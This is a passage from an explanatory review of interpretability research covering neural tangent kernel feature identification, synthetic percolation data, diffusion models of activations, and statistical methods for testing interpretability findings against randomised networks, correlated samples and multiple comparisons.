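which measures how much a training step on input x changes the output for input x′. In very wide networks with the standard scaling of initial weights, the kernel hardly changes during training. The network then learns the same function as a well-understood form of regression, and theorists can predict its average test error.

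This theory predicts activations poorly. If the weights barely move, which researchers call the lazy regime, hidden activations should be nearly the same before and after training, and a network with random weights would contain the same features as a trained one. The theory also overestimates how much data networks need.

Dividing the output of the last layer by the width, instead of by the standard square root of the width, repairs the theory. The weights must then move further to produce the same output, so hidden activations change during training even in infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues illustrate this by training 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the output, the neurons' weights grow and gather around the three target directions. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the weights hardly move but the loss still falls, so a falling loss does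 not show that a network has learned features.

The repaired theory implies a practical rule for scaling the learning rate with width. In transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under this rule but shifted with width under the standard scaling. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. The proof is for infinite width and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at the widths people use.

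PIRAMID, a research division launched in 2026 by PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence), wants to make this kind of repair routine. It applies statistical physics to interpretability. It considers individual weights too irregular to reason about and the overall loss too coarse, so it looks for statistics in between, such as the covariance between neurons or correlations between errors. PIRAMID says its theoretical projects share a procedure. They prove a statement in an idealised random model, identify the statistics of features or errors that follow from it, and test those statistics in realistic networks. It plans to extend the idealised models through "structural gates", specific kinds of difficulty that existing theories cannot handle. Each addition then has a reason, and the model stays simple enough to analyse.

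The theorem is certain to hold only in the idealised model, so the statistic it predicts has to be measured separately in a real network. If the statistic appears there too, this supports the theory but does not show that the network satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because other assumptions could lead to the same statistic.

### Tests of the neural tangent kernel

PIRAMID's most developed tool uses the NTK well outside the conditions for which theorists derived it. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computed the kernel of trained networks, where the lazy approximation no longer applies. For N inputs and a single output, the kernel is an N × N matrix. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every input, so it is a candidate feature. Lin conjectured that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would correspond to features the network uses.

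She first tested this on addition modulo 29, in which the sum starts again from 0 after 28. The network was a small MLP with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs (a, b). It reached perfect accuracy on these pairs first, then later and quite suddenly on the rest, a delay known as grokking. Researchers already knew the algorithm such a network learns. Its first layer computes waves of the form cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), and its second layer contains waves in a + b and a − b. There are 14 frequencies k, each with a sine and a cosine, so each family of waves spans 28 dimensions.

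The kernel's eigenvalues fell into two clear blocks of 56, each the size of two families. Lin measured how well each block aligned with each family, on a scale where 28 is perfect. The first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8, close to the 56 × 28/841 ≈ 1.86 expected by chance.

Comparison with the untrained network shows that only the second block's result is evidence of learning. The first block already matched the waves in a and b before training. Lin traces this to the inputs and the architecture. Part of the kernel is zero unless two pairs share a number, and it looks roughly the same if all the numbers are shifted, which is enough to produce waves. The second block's alignment with the waves in a + b was small at the start and rose fastest around the time grokking began. The random-direction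 control alone would not have distinguished the two blocks.

A one-layer transformer gave similar results. Such networks use only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. The one Lin describes used two, which leaves four dimensions to find. The leading eigenvectors at several layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 when compared with the relevant waves, while random vectors scored at most 0.16.

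In a language model the correct features are unknown, so Lin used grammar instead. She took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and labelled each by the grammar of the word that Gemma-3-270M predicted next. At each of the model's 18 layers she computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for the MLP's output weights. As a baseline, she used 25 directions per layer from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For each label, Lin chose the best direction on half of the passages and scored it on the other half with the AUROC, which is the probability that a passage with the label scores higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

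The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of 14 labels, by 0.034 on average. Its largest advantage was for plural words, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.72, while PCA did better on the third person, with 0.86 against 0.84. The test half contained only about 64 examples of each part of speech, which gives an AUROC near 0.8 a standard error of roughly 0.03. Most of the individual differences are therefore uncertain. The kernel's consistent advantage across labels is more persuasive, but the 13 results are not independent because some labels overlap, such as infinitives and verbs.

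PCA is also a fairly weak baseline here. The labels describe the model's next word, and the kernel is built from derivatives of the model's output, while PCA uses only the activations at one layer. Lin chose PCA because 65,000 tokens are too few to train an SAE. Google DeepMind has since released SAEs for this model in Gemma Scope 2, so a comparison is now possible, although those SAEs needed far more training data.

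Lin stressed that her findings were correlations. PIRAMID later reported an intervention on the modular addition task, in which removing the weight directions that correspond to the waves in a + b reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions. It gave no figures, and the claim does not extend to Gemma.

### Data with known features

A theory of learning also needs a theory of the data. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) proposes one based on the physics of randomly filled grids. Each point of a grid is filled with some probability, and neighbouring filled points form clusters. At a critical probability, an infinite cluster is about to appear. If the grid has many dimensions, theory fixes the statistics at this critical probability, so the researchers do not need to tune them. The number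 of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), so clusters twice as large are about 5.7 times rarer. Each cluster has a fractal dimension of 4, regardless of the grid's exact number of dimensions.

The features come from joining the points of a cluster in random order. Each new link merges two groups, and the merged group gets a hidden variable with a random value. The groups form a tree of categories, so a point belongs to a small group, a larger one that contains it, and so on up to the whole cluster. The network takes a point's position as input and must predict the scaled sum of the values of all the point's groups. In a cluster of 200,000 points, the average point belongs to about √(π × 200,000/2) ≈ 560 merged groups.

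This structure resembles what SAE researchers have seen in language models, where larger dictionaries often split a general latent into more specific ones. Because the hidden variables are known, one could check whether an SAE recovers them or produces others. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson leave that test to future work. They first tested whether linear probes could read the hidden variables from the activations of a small MLP with residual connections.

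The probes had lower errors on the activations than on the raw input, but this advantage shrank for larger groups, which are easier to recognise from position alone. The researchers found no clear progression across layers to suggest that the network builds up the hierarchy step by step.

It is not clear how much the network learned about the hierarchy. On the single-cluster data, its predictions explained 94% of the variance in the targets, compared with 51% for linear regression, but copying the target value of the nearest known point also explained 94%. The probes worked best on the hidden layers of the MLP blocks. These layers are four times as wide as the residual stream, and even a random nonlinear expansion can make a variable easier to read linearly. Probing an untrained network would show how much of this advantage came from training. For now, the percolation model is promising for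 testing tools, but there is no demonstration yet that language has this structure. The model represents categories within categories, but not how parts combine into a sentence.

### Describing activations without a theory

One can also learn the statistics of activations directly from data, without deriving anything. Luo and colleagues did this with the diffusion models mentioned earlier. During training, they mixed each real activation z with random noise ε:

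zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε

where t sets the amount of noise. The network received zₜ and t and had to predict ε − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Nothing in this training rewards sparsity.

The researchers trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on the middle layer of a Llama model with about one billion. The loss followed

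L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the distance to the floor of 0.52. For the largest version, with about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the formula gives a loss of 0.76. To halve the remaining 0.24 would take about 10²¹ operations.

As the loss fell, the diffusion models also became more useful. Their neurons could track single concepts, although they weren't trained to. Across 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron of the diffusion model reached an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the Llama model's own MLP neurons and 0.70 for SAE latents. The sparsity penalty therefore does not seem necessary for finding units that track concepts.

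The scaling law itself has no explanation. Nothing in the method says why the exponent should be 0.169 or why the floor should be 0.52. A simple null model helps to interpret the floor. Suppose activations were purely Gaussian, with every coordinate scaled to variance 1 as in this training, that all values of t were equally common, and that the loss is an average over coordinates. The lowest possible loss would then be

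(π/2) × (average of √λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Without any correlations, every eigenvalue is 1 and the floor is 1.57. With correlations it is lower, and it equals 0.52 if the average square root is 0.33. The measured floor thus points to strong structure, but that structure might be no more than ordinary correlation between coordinates. Computing the average from real activations would settle how much is left for a more interesting theory to explain.

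The diffusion model also describes the activation of one token at one layer, so it contains no information about how activations at different tokens or layers depend on each other. Its largest version has about three times as many parameters as the model it describes. Even if it reproduces the statistics very well, researchers still have a second network to interpret.

### What averages and solvable models leave out

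Critics can object that averages hide the mechanisms that matter. The feature discussed earlier, which occurs once in ten million tokens and is a fifth as long as the rest of the activation, raises the average squared length by about four parts in a billion. No realistic test of a covariance formula would detect that, yet the feature could be decisive for the model's output on the few texts in which it occurs.

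Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They want a theory that "sacrifices detail in favor of insight", and they expect to need interpretability research to connect it with a model's behaviour. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand training, but it is less useful for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour. PIRAMID is trying to reduce this problem by developing a theory of errors on individual test examples. The theory would use the similarity of related test examples to particular training examples to predict which ones a network learns or misses together. So far it covers only models whose features stay fixed during training.

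The other common objection is that solvable models omit too much. Deep linear networks cannot compute nonlinear functions, and lazy networks do not learn features. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of single parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model, and their best example is the learning-rate rule. They concede that no unified solvable model has both kinds of nonlinearity and that theorists cannot yet predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. Candidate explanations for these exponents include the dimension of the data, the frequencies of different tasks, and superposition, which in one theory makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to width.

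The reply shows that theory can improve training, but the learning-rate rule reveals little about what a trained model represents. PIRAMID's kernel work comes closer, since it starts from a theoretical quantity and ends with measurements on a language model. But it skips the first step of the group's own procedure, because nobody has proved why the kernel should pick out features outside the lazy regime. Within months, PrincInt aims to complete a full example in which a statistic derived from theory predicts and explains a change in what a real network can do.

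## The case for treating findings as statistical estimates

Only a comparison with the untrained network showed which of Lin's results on modular addition came from training. Researchers who hold the third view want such comparisons to be routine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, makes their case. It treats an explanation of a neural network as a parameter that researchers estimate from a finite record of the network's computation. Like any other estimate, an explanation then needs a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with a null model, and an analysis of whether the observations could determine it uniquely.

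*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgements, so researchers may have picked favourable cases. It suggests that statisticians could define a measure, similar to explained variance in regression, of how much of a model's behaviour is explained by a proposed circuit (a subset of the network's components thought to carry out a task).

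### The dead salmon

In the brain-imaging study *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A scan of this kind contains about 130,000 small cubes, or voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a response to the photographs. The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no response passes once in a thousand tests, so about 130 voxels per scan should pass by chance. In their full paper, they report an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity. The cluster disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests, even at much looser thresholds.

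*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a similar demonstration. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the principal components at every layer with the sentiment of the review. Some of these correlations had p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 meets that threshold, and about one in twenty should do so by chance. A linear probe also predicted sentiment with some success on held-out sentences, although the network had not been trained.

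A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove the correlations. If there were 500 combinations, for example, the simplest correction would raise the required correlation to about 0.22. But it would not remove the probe's success, because the pattern the probe found is real. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the average over a sentence still depends on which words it contains. A probe can therefore learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews, which is a fact about film reviews rather than about what training does to BERT.

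Bennett and colleagues point out another error that the correction does not fix. If researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, and then report the correlation from the same data, the estimate will be too high.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Estimation error comes from the particular data, random seed or settings that researchers happened to use. Examples include the chance correlations in the random BERT and the sampling noise in Lin's comparison of the kernel with PCA.

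Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, if the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and researchers describe them with a single direction, the best direction captures exactly half of the variance, however many sentences they record.

Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or some 45,000 combinations. They also started from a candidate algorithm, searched for parts of the network that might implement it, and found 159 perfect mappings. The network was small enough to search exhaustively,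 so these counts are weak evidence of how many explanations would fit a language model.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices in their analysis. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just the same explanation in different notation. The SAE scaling curves that Michaud and colleagues analyzed have a related problem, since a power law can reflect either new features or finer divisions of old ones.

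The remaining failure is measuring something other than what the claim is about. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) trained linear probes on a network that generates molecules. The probes predicted drug-likeness from the network's representations of 32,054 molecules with a score of 0.586. They scored 0.581 on an untrained copy of the network, and the gap was at most 0.036 for every other property. Training did have an effect, because only the trained network could generate good molecules, but the probes did not measure that effect. Their scores are therefore not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

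Estimation error is the only one of the four failures that shrinks as the dataset grows. Even with a billion tokens, the circle of weekdays would still be half explained, and the untrained network would be just as easy to probe.

### Explanations as surrogate models

To make these distinctions precise, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that should answer certain questions about the network correctly. Researchers specify an interpretability task by choosing three things:

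- μ, a probability distribution over the queries that the explanation should answer
- 𝓔, the set of admissible explanations
- D, a measure of the discrepancy between two answers

The expected error, or risk, of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer of e to q), over queries q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, the task is misspecified. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the activation space.

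For a sentiment probe, each query is an activation x, and the correct answer is the label of the review it came from. The admissible explanations are the linear rules that classify a review as positive if w·x + b > 0. If D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the probe's error rate.

BERT's activations have 768 entries. With only 300 sentences, infinitely many choices of the probe's weights w and bias b will normally classify every sentence correctly, even with shuffled labels. Perfect accuracy on these sentences is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labeled property, so researchers test probes on held-out data. They also need some restriction, such as a penalty on large weights, to select one choice of w and b.

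The probe's queries are all observational, since none of them measures how the output changes when the activation changes along w. Supporting a claim that the network uses this direction requires interventions in μ.

The same scheme covers causal methods. In one, researchers replace an activation with one from another input and check whether a proposed algorithm predicts the new output. The usual accuracy score for this test is 1 − L if D is again 0 or 1.

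### Why a perfect fit may not be enough

The same paper uses a tiny network to show how interventions can answer a question that observations cannot. The input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To evaluate a proposed circuit, researchers set every node outside it to 0 and compare the circuit's output with the full network's.

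| Proposed circuit | Error without interventions | Error with A set to 1 | Error with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nodes | p | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| B only | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all match the network perfectly, and more data would not distinguish them. A preference for small circuits rules out the one with both nodes, which is the only complete description, and cannot decide between the other two because A and B are interchangeable. If researchers set A to 1, the network outputs 1 for every input, but the circuit with only B still copies X and is wrong whenever X is 0. Once researchers have intervened on both nodes, only the complete circuit has no errors.

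The paper calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination. It mainly affects causal methods, and the remedy is to use more varied queries. Probes and SAEs are more prone to underspecification, in which a flexible method has many equally good solutions. The remedy there is to allow fewer explanations. Using fewer queries never makes an exact explanation easier to identify, because every explanation that answered the original queries correctly still answers the remaining ones correctly. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the method happened to return.

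### A test against randomised networks

To test a finding from a trained network, researchers first choose a statistic T, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then make B copies of the network with random weights, repeat the whole analysis on each copy, and compute

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as in the trained network) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would reach p ≤ 0.05 at most 5% of the time. With 100 copies, the trained network must beat at least 96 to reach that threshold. With 20 copies, it can reach the threshold only by beating all of them.

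*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks in each. The first task used 1,000 sentences to probe for sentiment. Probes on every layer of the pretrained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. This does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. Its advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers. Those networks also set a strong baseline, because the probes used activations averaged over each sentence, and individual words reveal so much about sentiment. The test also had limited power, since each probe fitted 768 weights to 900 sentences.

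The second task was to identify parts of speech, using 500 sentences. BERT did well at every layer compared with always guessing the most common label, but only the middle layers stood out compared with the randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the token, since a word like "the" is a determiner in almost any context.

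The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. The comparison networks had randomised blocks but kept the trained input vectors for words (embeddings). The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% at the last layer of the randomised networks. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, mainly because the randomised networks differed so little from each other. This is good evidence that the trained blocks contribute spatial information, but much of the "world map" was already in the embeddings.

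### Which null to choose

Comparing a finding with a null model tests whether the finding depends on whatever the null model changes, so the same finding can pass one test and fail another. The table lists the main null models.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Did training produce the finding? |
| Some or all blocks random | Embeddings and any other blocks | Do these blocks add anything to the rest of the network? |
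| Randomly rotated activations | Lengths and angles | Does the finding depend on particular coordinates? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and training up to that point | When did the structure appear? |
| Shuffled labels | All activations | Would the analysis find a pattern in meaningless labels? |

A network with random weights is a stricter null than a set of random vectors, because it has structure even before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) fed random sequences to small untrained transformers and recorded the token each model ranked most likely to come next. The most common prediction appeared 58.5 times as often as expected by chance. Researchers who compare a trained network with random vectors could therefore mistake structure that comes from the architecture for a result of training.

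Some findings survive this comparison fairly well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw coordinates of three models. None passed the threshold for discovery in untrained copies of Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 passed in an untrained Mistral model. The paper used only one random seed, so the formula above could not give a p-value below 0.5. But the average score was 0.80 for the trained Qwen model and 0.61 for the untrained one, a large enough gap that more seeds would probably not change the conclusion.

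Randomising only the blocks separates the contribution of context from that of the words themselves. Researchers must also decide whether to train the embeddings on the task. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent who did what to whom, trains the embeddings and the output layer in both the pretrained and the random network. Both networks then have the same number of trainable parameters, so any difference in performance must come from the blocks.

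Randomly rotating the activations is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives identical predictions. But it is a good test of claims about single neurons. For instance, it would spread massive activations over all the coordinates without changing the length of the vector.

Checkpoints show when something became readable, and the checkpoint at step 0 is an untrained network. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 at step 0 on tasks that required comparing two numbers. With shuffled labels they scored below 0.56, close to the chance level of 0.5. Someone who checked only the shuffled labels might have concluded that the model had learned to compare numbers. The paper suggests that the probe learned a value for each number from its token, which was possible because the same numbers appeared in the training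 and test pairs.

Interventions need null models too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether changing an activation along a particular direction alters the model's output, and compares the effect with those of two control directions. One is obtained by repeating the fit with shuffled labels, which shows whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. The other is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as real activations, which shows whether any typical direction would have the same effect.

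Researchers can also require a finding to pass several tests at once. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null one of its most consequential decisions. The study searched the representations of biological models for known regulatory links between genes. Its weakest null shuffled each feature across genes. A stricter one shuffled the labels only among pairs of genes with similar joint activity and numbers of connections, so that a model could not pass just by recording which genes are active together. In the strictest audit, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

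These tests take little computation for probes, because researchers can make a random network without training it and fit a linear probe in seconds. They take far more for SAEs, because researchers have to train new SAEs on every randomised network. Repeating all of the first Gemma Scope for 20 random copies would take about three times as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. Smaller studies are feasible, and some have found apparently interpretable latents in random transformers.

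### Other views

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses several alternatives to its position. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The paper argues that many improvements so far, such as less flexible probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Others would treat explanations as descriptive statistics, as an average describes a set of incomes. Descriptive statistics can answer observational questions, but they can't establish that a component carries out a particular step, because that claim concerns what would happen if the component changed.

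Engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful. The paper also aims for useful explanations, but a benchmark of usefulness still needs a baseline. A probe that helps filter harmful texts, for example, might do almost as well on an untrained network. The framework is not intended for exploratory work that generates hypotheses, which arguably includes much of the research on SAEs. Researchers can also still choose the queries and admissible explanations that favour their preferred answer, although under the framework they should disclose the choice.

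The most fundamental disagreement is with realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. The paper is more pragmatic and holds that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, although the best explanation is objective once researchers have fixed the task. A realist can reply that non-identifiability is a limitation of the evidence. A network with fixed weights performs a definite computation, and there may be one true explanation of it even if present methods cannot single it out. The network with nodes A and B supports this reply, since its complete description was correct all along and two interventions were enough to identify it.

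The paper accepts that a true mechanism may exist, but argues that realists need identifiability most, because they claim to have found the one correct explanation. In the example, the researchers could also see in advance which nodes were redundant, but in a language model, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody yet knows which interventions would separate them.

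## Sampling errors that more data removes and those it leaves

Estimation error shrinks more slowly than the number of tokens suggests, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. A very large sample can make the errors that don't shrink harder to notice, because the error bars become narrow even around a wrong estimate.

### Tokens from the same document

Suppose researchers average some quantity, such as the activation of a latent, over n tokens. The tokens come in blocks of b, one block per document. Every value has variance σ², two values from the same block have correlation r, and different blocks are independent. The average over one block then has variance

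(bσ² + b(b − 1)rσ²) / b² = (σ²/b)(1 + (b − 1)r)

The first term in the bracket adds up the variances of the b values, and the second adds up the covariances between them. Averaging n/b independent blocks divides this by n/b and leaves

(σ²/n)(1 + (b − 1)r)

An average of n_eff independent values would have variance σ²/n_eff. The two are equal if

n_eff = n / (1 + (b − 1)r)

which is the effective sample size. For 500 million tokens in blocks of 512, with an assumed correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 26.55 and the effective sample is about 19 million. The true standard error is about five times the one that the usual formula gives.

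| Correlation within a block | Effective sample size | Independent tokens per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 million | 512 |
| 0.001 | 331 million | 339 |
| 0.01 | 82 million | 84 |
| 0.05 | 19 million | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 million | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 million | 1 |

The correlation r depends on what researchers average. A latent for French text stays active through a whole French document, so its r is close to 1 and the effective sample size is little more than the number of documents. A latent for apostrophes probably has an r near 0.

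In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured this kind of dependence for whole activation vectors. They centred the activations, scaled them to an average squared length of 1, and took the average inner product between two positions in the same text. This autocorrelation is the vector version of r. In five language models, it fell as the distance between positions grew, then levelled off at a plateau that was higher in deeper layers. Shuffling the tokens within each text flattened the curve, and the height of the flat curve is the average r that the formula needs. Subtracting each text's mean activation removed the plateau, so the plateau came from a component that all tokens of a text share.

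Tokens are dependent in untrained networks too. Cagnetta and Acevedo also studied a five-block transformer for an artificial language. Before training, the correlation between positions was 0.013 after the first block and 0.066 after the fourth, because nearly uniform attention gives every position an average of the text before it. An r of 0.05 is therefore not extreme, and researchers who use random networks as null models need the same correction.

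The shared component contains information, such as the text's topic. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed every active SAE latent from the activations, the autocorrelation fell by 44 to 68%, depending on the model and the corpus. Removing one persistent latent lowered it by 3 to 13%, and removing a latent that was active but not persistent lowered it by at most 0.7%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction continues after the token that activates it, and decays more slowly in natural documents than in a shuffled control. Subtracting each text's mean would make the rows more independent, but it would also delete some of this information.

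A single value of r is also a simplification. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation between two activations depends on their position in the text as well as the distance between them. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the span of the previous 500 tokens' activations. Chance accounts for part of that figure, since 500 unrelated directions would capture 22% of the variance of a random 2,304-dimensional vector, and Lubana and colleagues plotted a baseline for comparison. They also point out that the usual SAE objective treats tokens as independent.

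Researchers can correct for this by treating the document as the unit of sampling. They can draw whole documents at random with replacement, repeat the analysis on many such samples, and use the spread of the results as the standard error. This requires no estimate of r. They can also collect data more efficiently by saving fewer tokens per document. With r = 0.05, a document provides at most 1/r = 20 independent tokens, however long it is. Saving only 20 tokens from each of the 977,000 blocks would give an effective sample of 10 million, more than half of the original 19 million, using 4% of the storage.

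### Covariance matrices

Many of the statistics in the previous sections, such as principal components, come from the covariance matrix of the activations. For a width of 2,304, this matrix has 2.7 million distinct entries. The estimate of each entry may be quite accurate, but the errors combine when researchers compute eigenvalues.

Suppose the activations have no structure at all, with d independent coordinates of variance 1. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is then 1. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, the eigenvalues estimated from n independent rows nevertheless spread out between

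(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²

when d and n are both large.

| Independent rows for d = 2,304 | d/n | Range of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 23,040 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 230,400 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 2,304,000 | 0.001 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

In 23,040 rows of pure noise, the strongest principal component appears to have almost four times the variance of the weakest. Each tenfold increase in the sample size narrows the range of variances by a factor of about three.

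Noise also distorts real structure. If one direction has a true variance of 1.5 and all others have 1, the same theory predicts an estimated variance of about 1.8 for that direction at d/n = 0.1. The estimated direction has an overlap of only 0.71 with the true one, compared with 0.997 at d/n = 0.001. At d/n = 0.1, a direction with a true variance below about 1.32 would not stand out at all.

Large activation datasets largely solve this problem. Dependence between tokens adds less error to covariances than to averages, because for Gaussian activations with correlation r between tokens, the products averaged to estimate a covariance have correlation r². With r = 0.05, the 500 million tokens give a covariance estimate about as precise as 220 million independent tokens would. Directions that encode something constant through a document, such as its language, have a much higher r, so their variances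 remain less certain.

For its 2023 blog post *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, the AI safety company Conjecture computed the covariance of the residual stream in GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, from about 10,000 text sequences. The eigenvalues fell with rank roughly as a power law. Sampling noise alone could not produce a power law that extends over several powers of ten. Even if each sequence counted as a single observation and the true eigenvalues all equaled 1, noise would spread the estimates only from 0.52 to 1.63, a factor of about three.

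When the sample is smaller, researchers can shuffle each coordinate separately across the rows. This preserves each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled data show what noise alone would produce. Researchers can also estimate the principal directions from one set of documents and measure the variance along them in another.

### Effects too small to matter

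For independent observations, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n. With 100 million observations it is 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.0003 is three standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.003. But that correlation explains only 0.000009% of the variance. If half of the tokens have the label that a latent is supposed to detect, a token with the label would score higher than one without it in about 50.02% of comparisons.

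Even this weak evidence can disappear once dependence between tokens is taken into account. If 500 million tokens are treated as independent, the correlation is 6.7 standard errors from zero. With an effective sample of 19 million, it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The true correlation between two properties of text is almost never exactly zero, because code differs from prose and long documents differ from short ones. It is therefore more useful to decide in advance how large a correlation would have to be to matter, and then report the estimate with its uncertainty, than to collect more data to settle whether the correlation is zero. If the threshold is 0.05, around 10,000 independent observations are often enough, because they give a standard error of 0.01.

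Researchers also need a measure of effect size that suits the feature. Suppose half of all tokens have the label, and a latent fires on only one token in ten million, always one with the label. Its correlation with the label is also 0.0003, because the latent almost never fires. The share of its activations that fall on tokens with the label, here 100%, is much more informative.

### Thousands of tests at once

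If an SAE has 32,000 latents that are all unrelated to some label, and researchers test each at the 5% level, about 1,600 will pass. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0000016 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

False discovery rate (FDR) control is a compromise. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

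kth smallest p-value ≤ kq/m

where q is the false discovery rate they will accept. They then report the first k latents. Suppose that m is 32,000, q is 0.1 and the procedure reports 1,000 latents. The largest p-value on the list is then at most 0.0031. Even if every latent were null, only about 100 should fall below that value by chance, which is a tenth of the list. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they depend on each other in certain positive ways.

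None of these procedures can correct p-values that were calculated incorrectly. Suppose the label is the same throughout each document, like the sentiment of a review, and researchers treat the 500 million tokens as independent even though they come in blocks of 512. If r is 0.05 for every latent, the standard deviation of the test statistics is about five times too large. About 22,500 of the 32,000 null latents then pass the 5% test, and around 11,000 pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

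### Knockoffs for SAE latents

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a different method, Model-X knockoffs, to SAE latents. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same relationships with the other latents but is generated without using the labels. More precisely, swapping any set of latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all latents and knockoffs unchanged. A latent that adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents contain is then equally likely to look more or less important than its knockoff.

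Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of the small model Pythia-70M, and 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and generated a knockoff for each. He then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that sets many of its weights β to zero. The score of latent j was

Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

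Null latents should have positive and negative scores equally often. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method selects latents with W ≥ t, where t is the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents, or 25%. The inequality implies that at most 11 latents had scores of −0.158 or lower.

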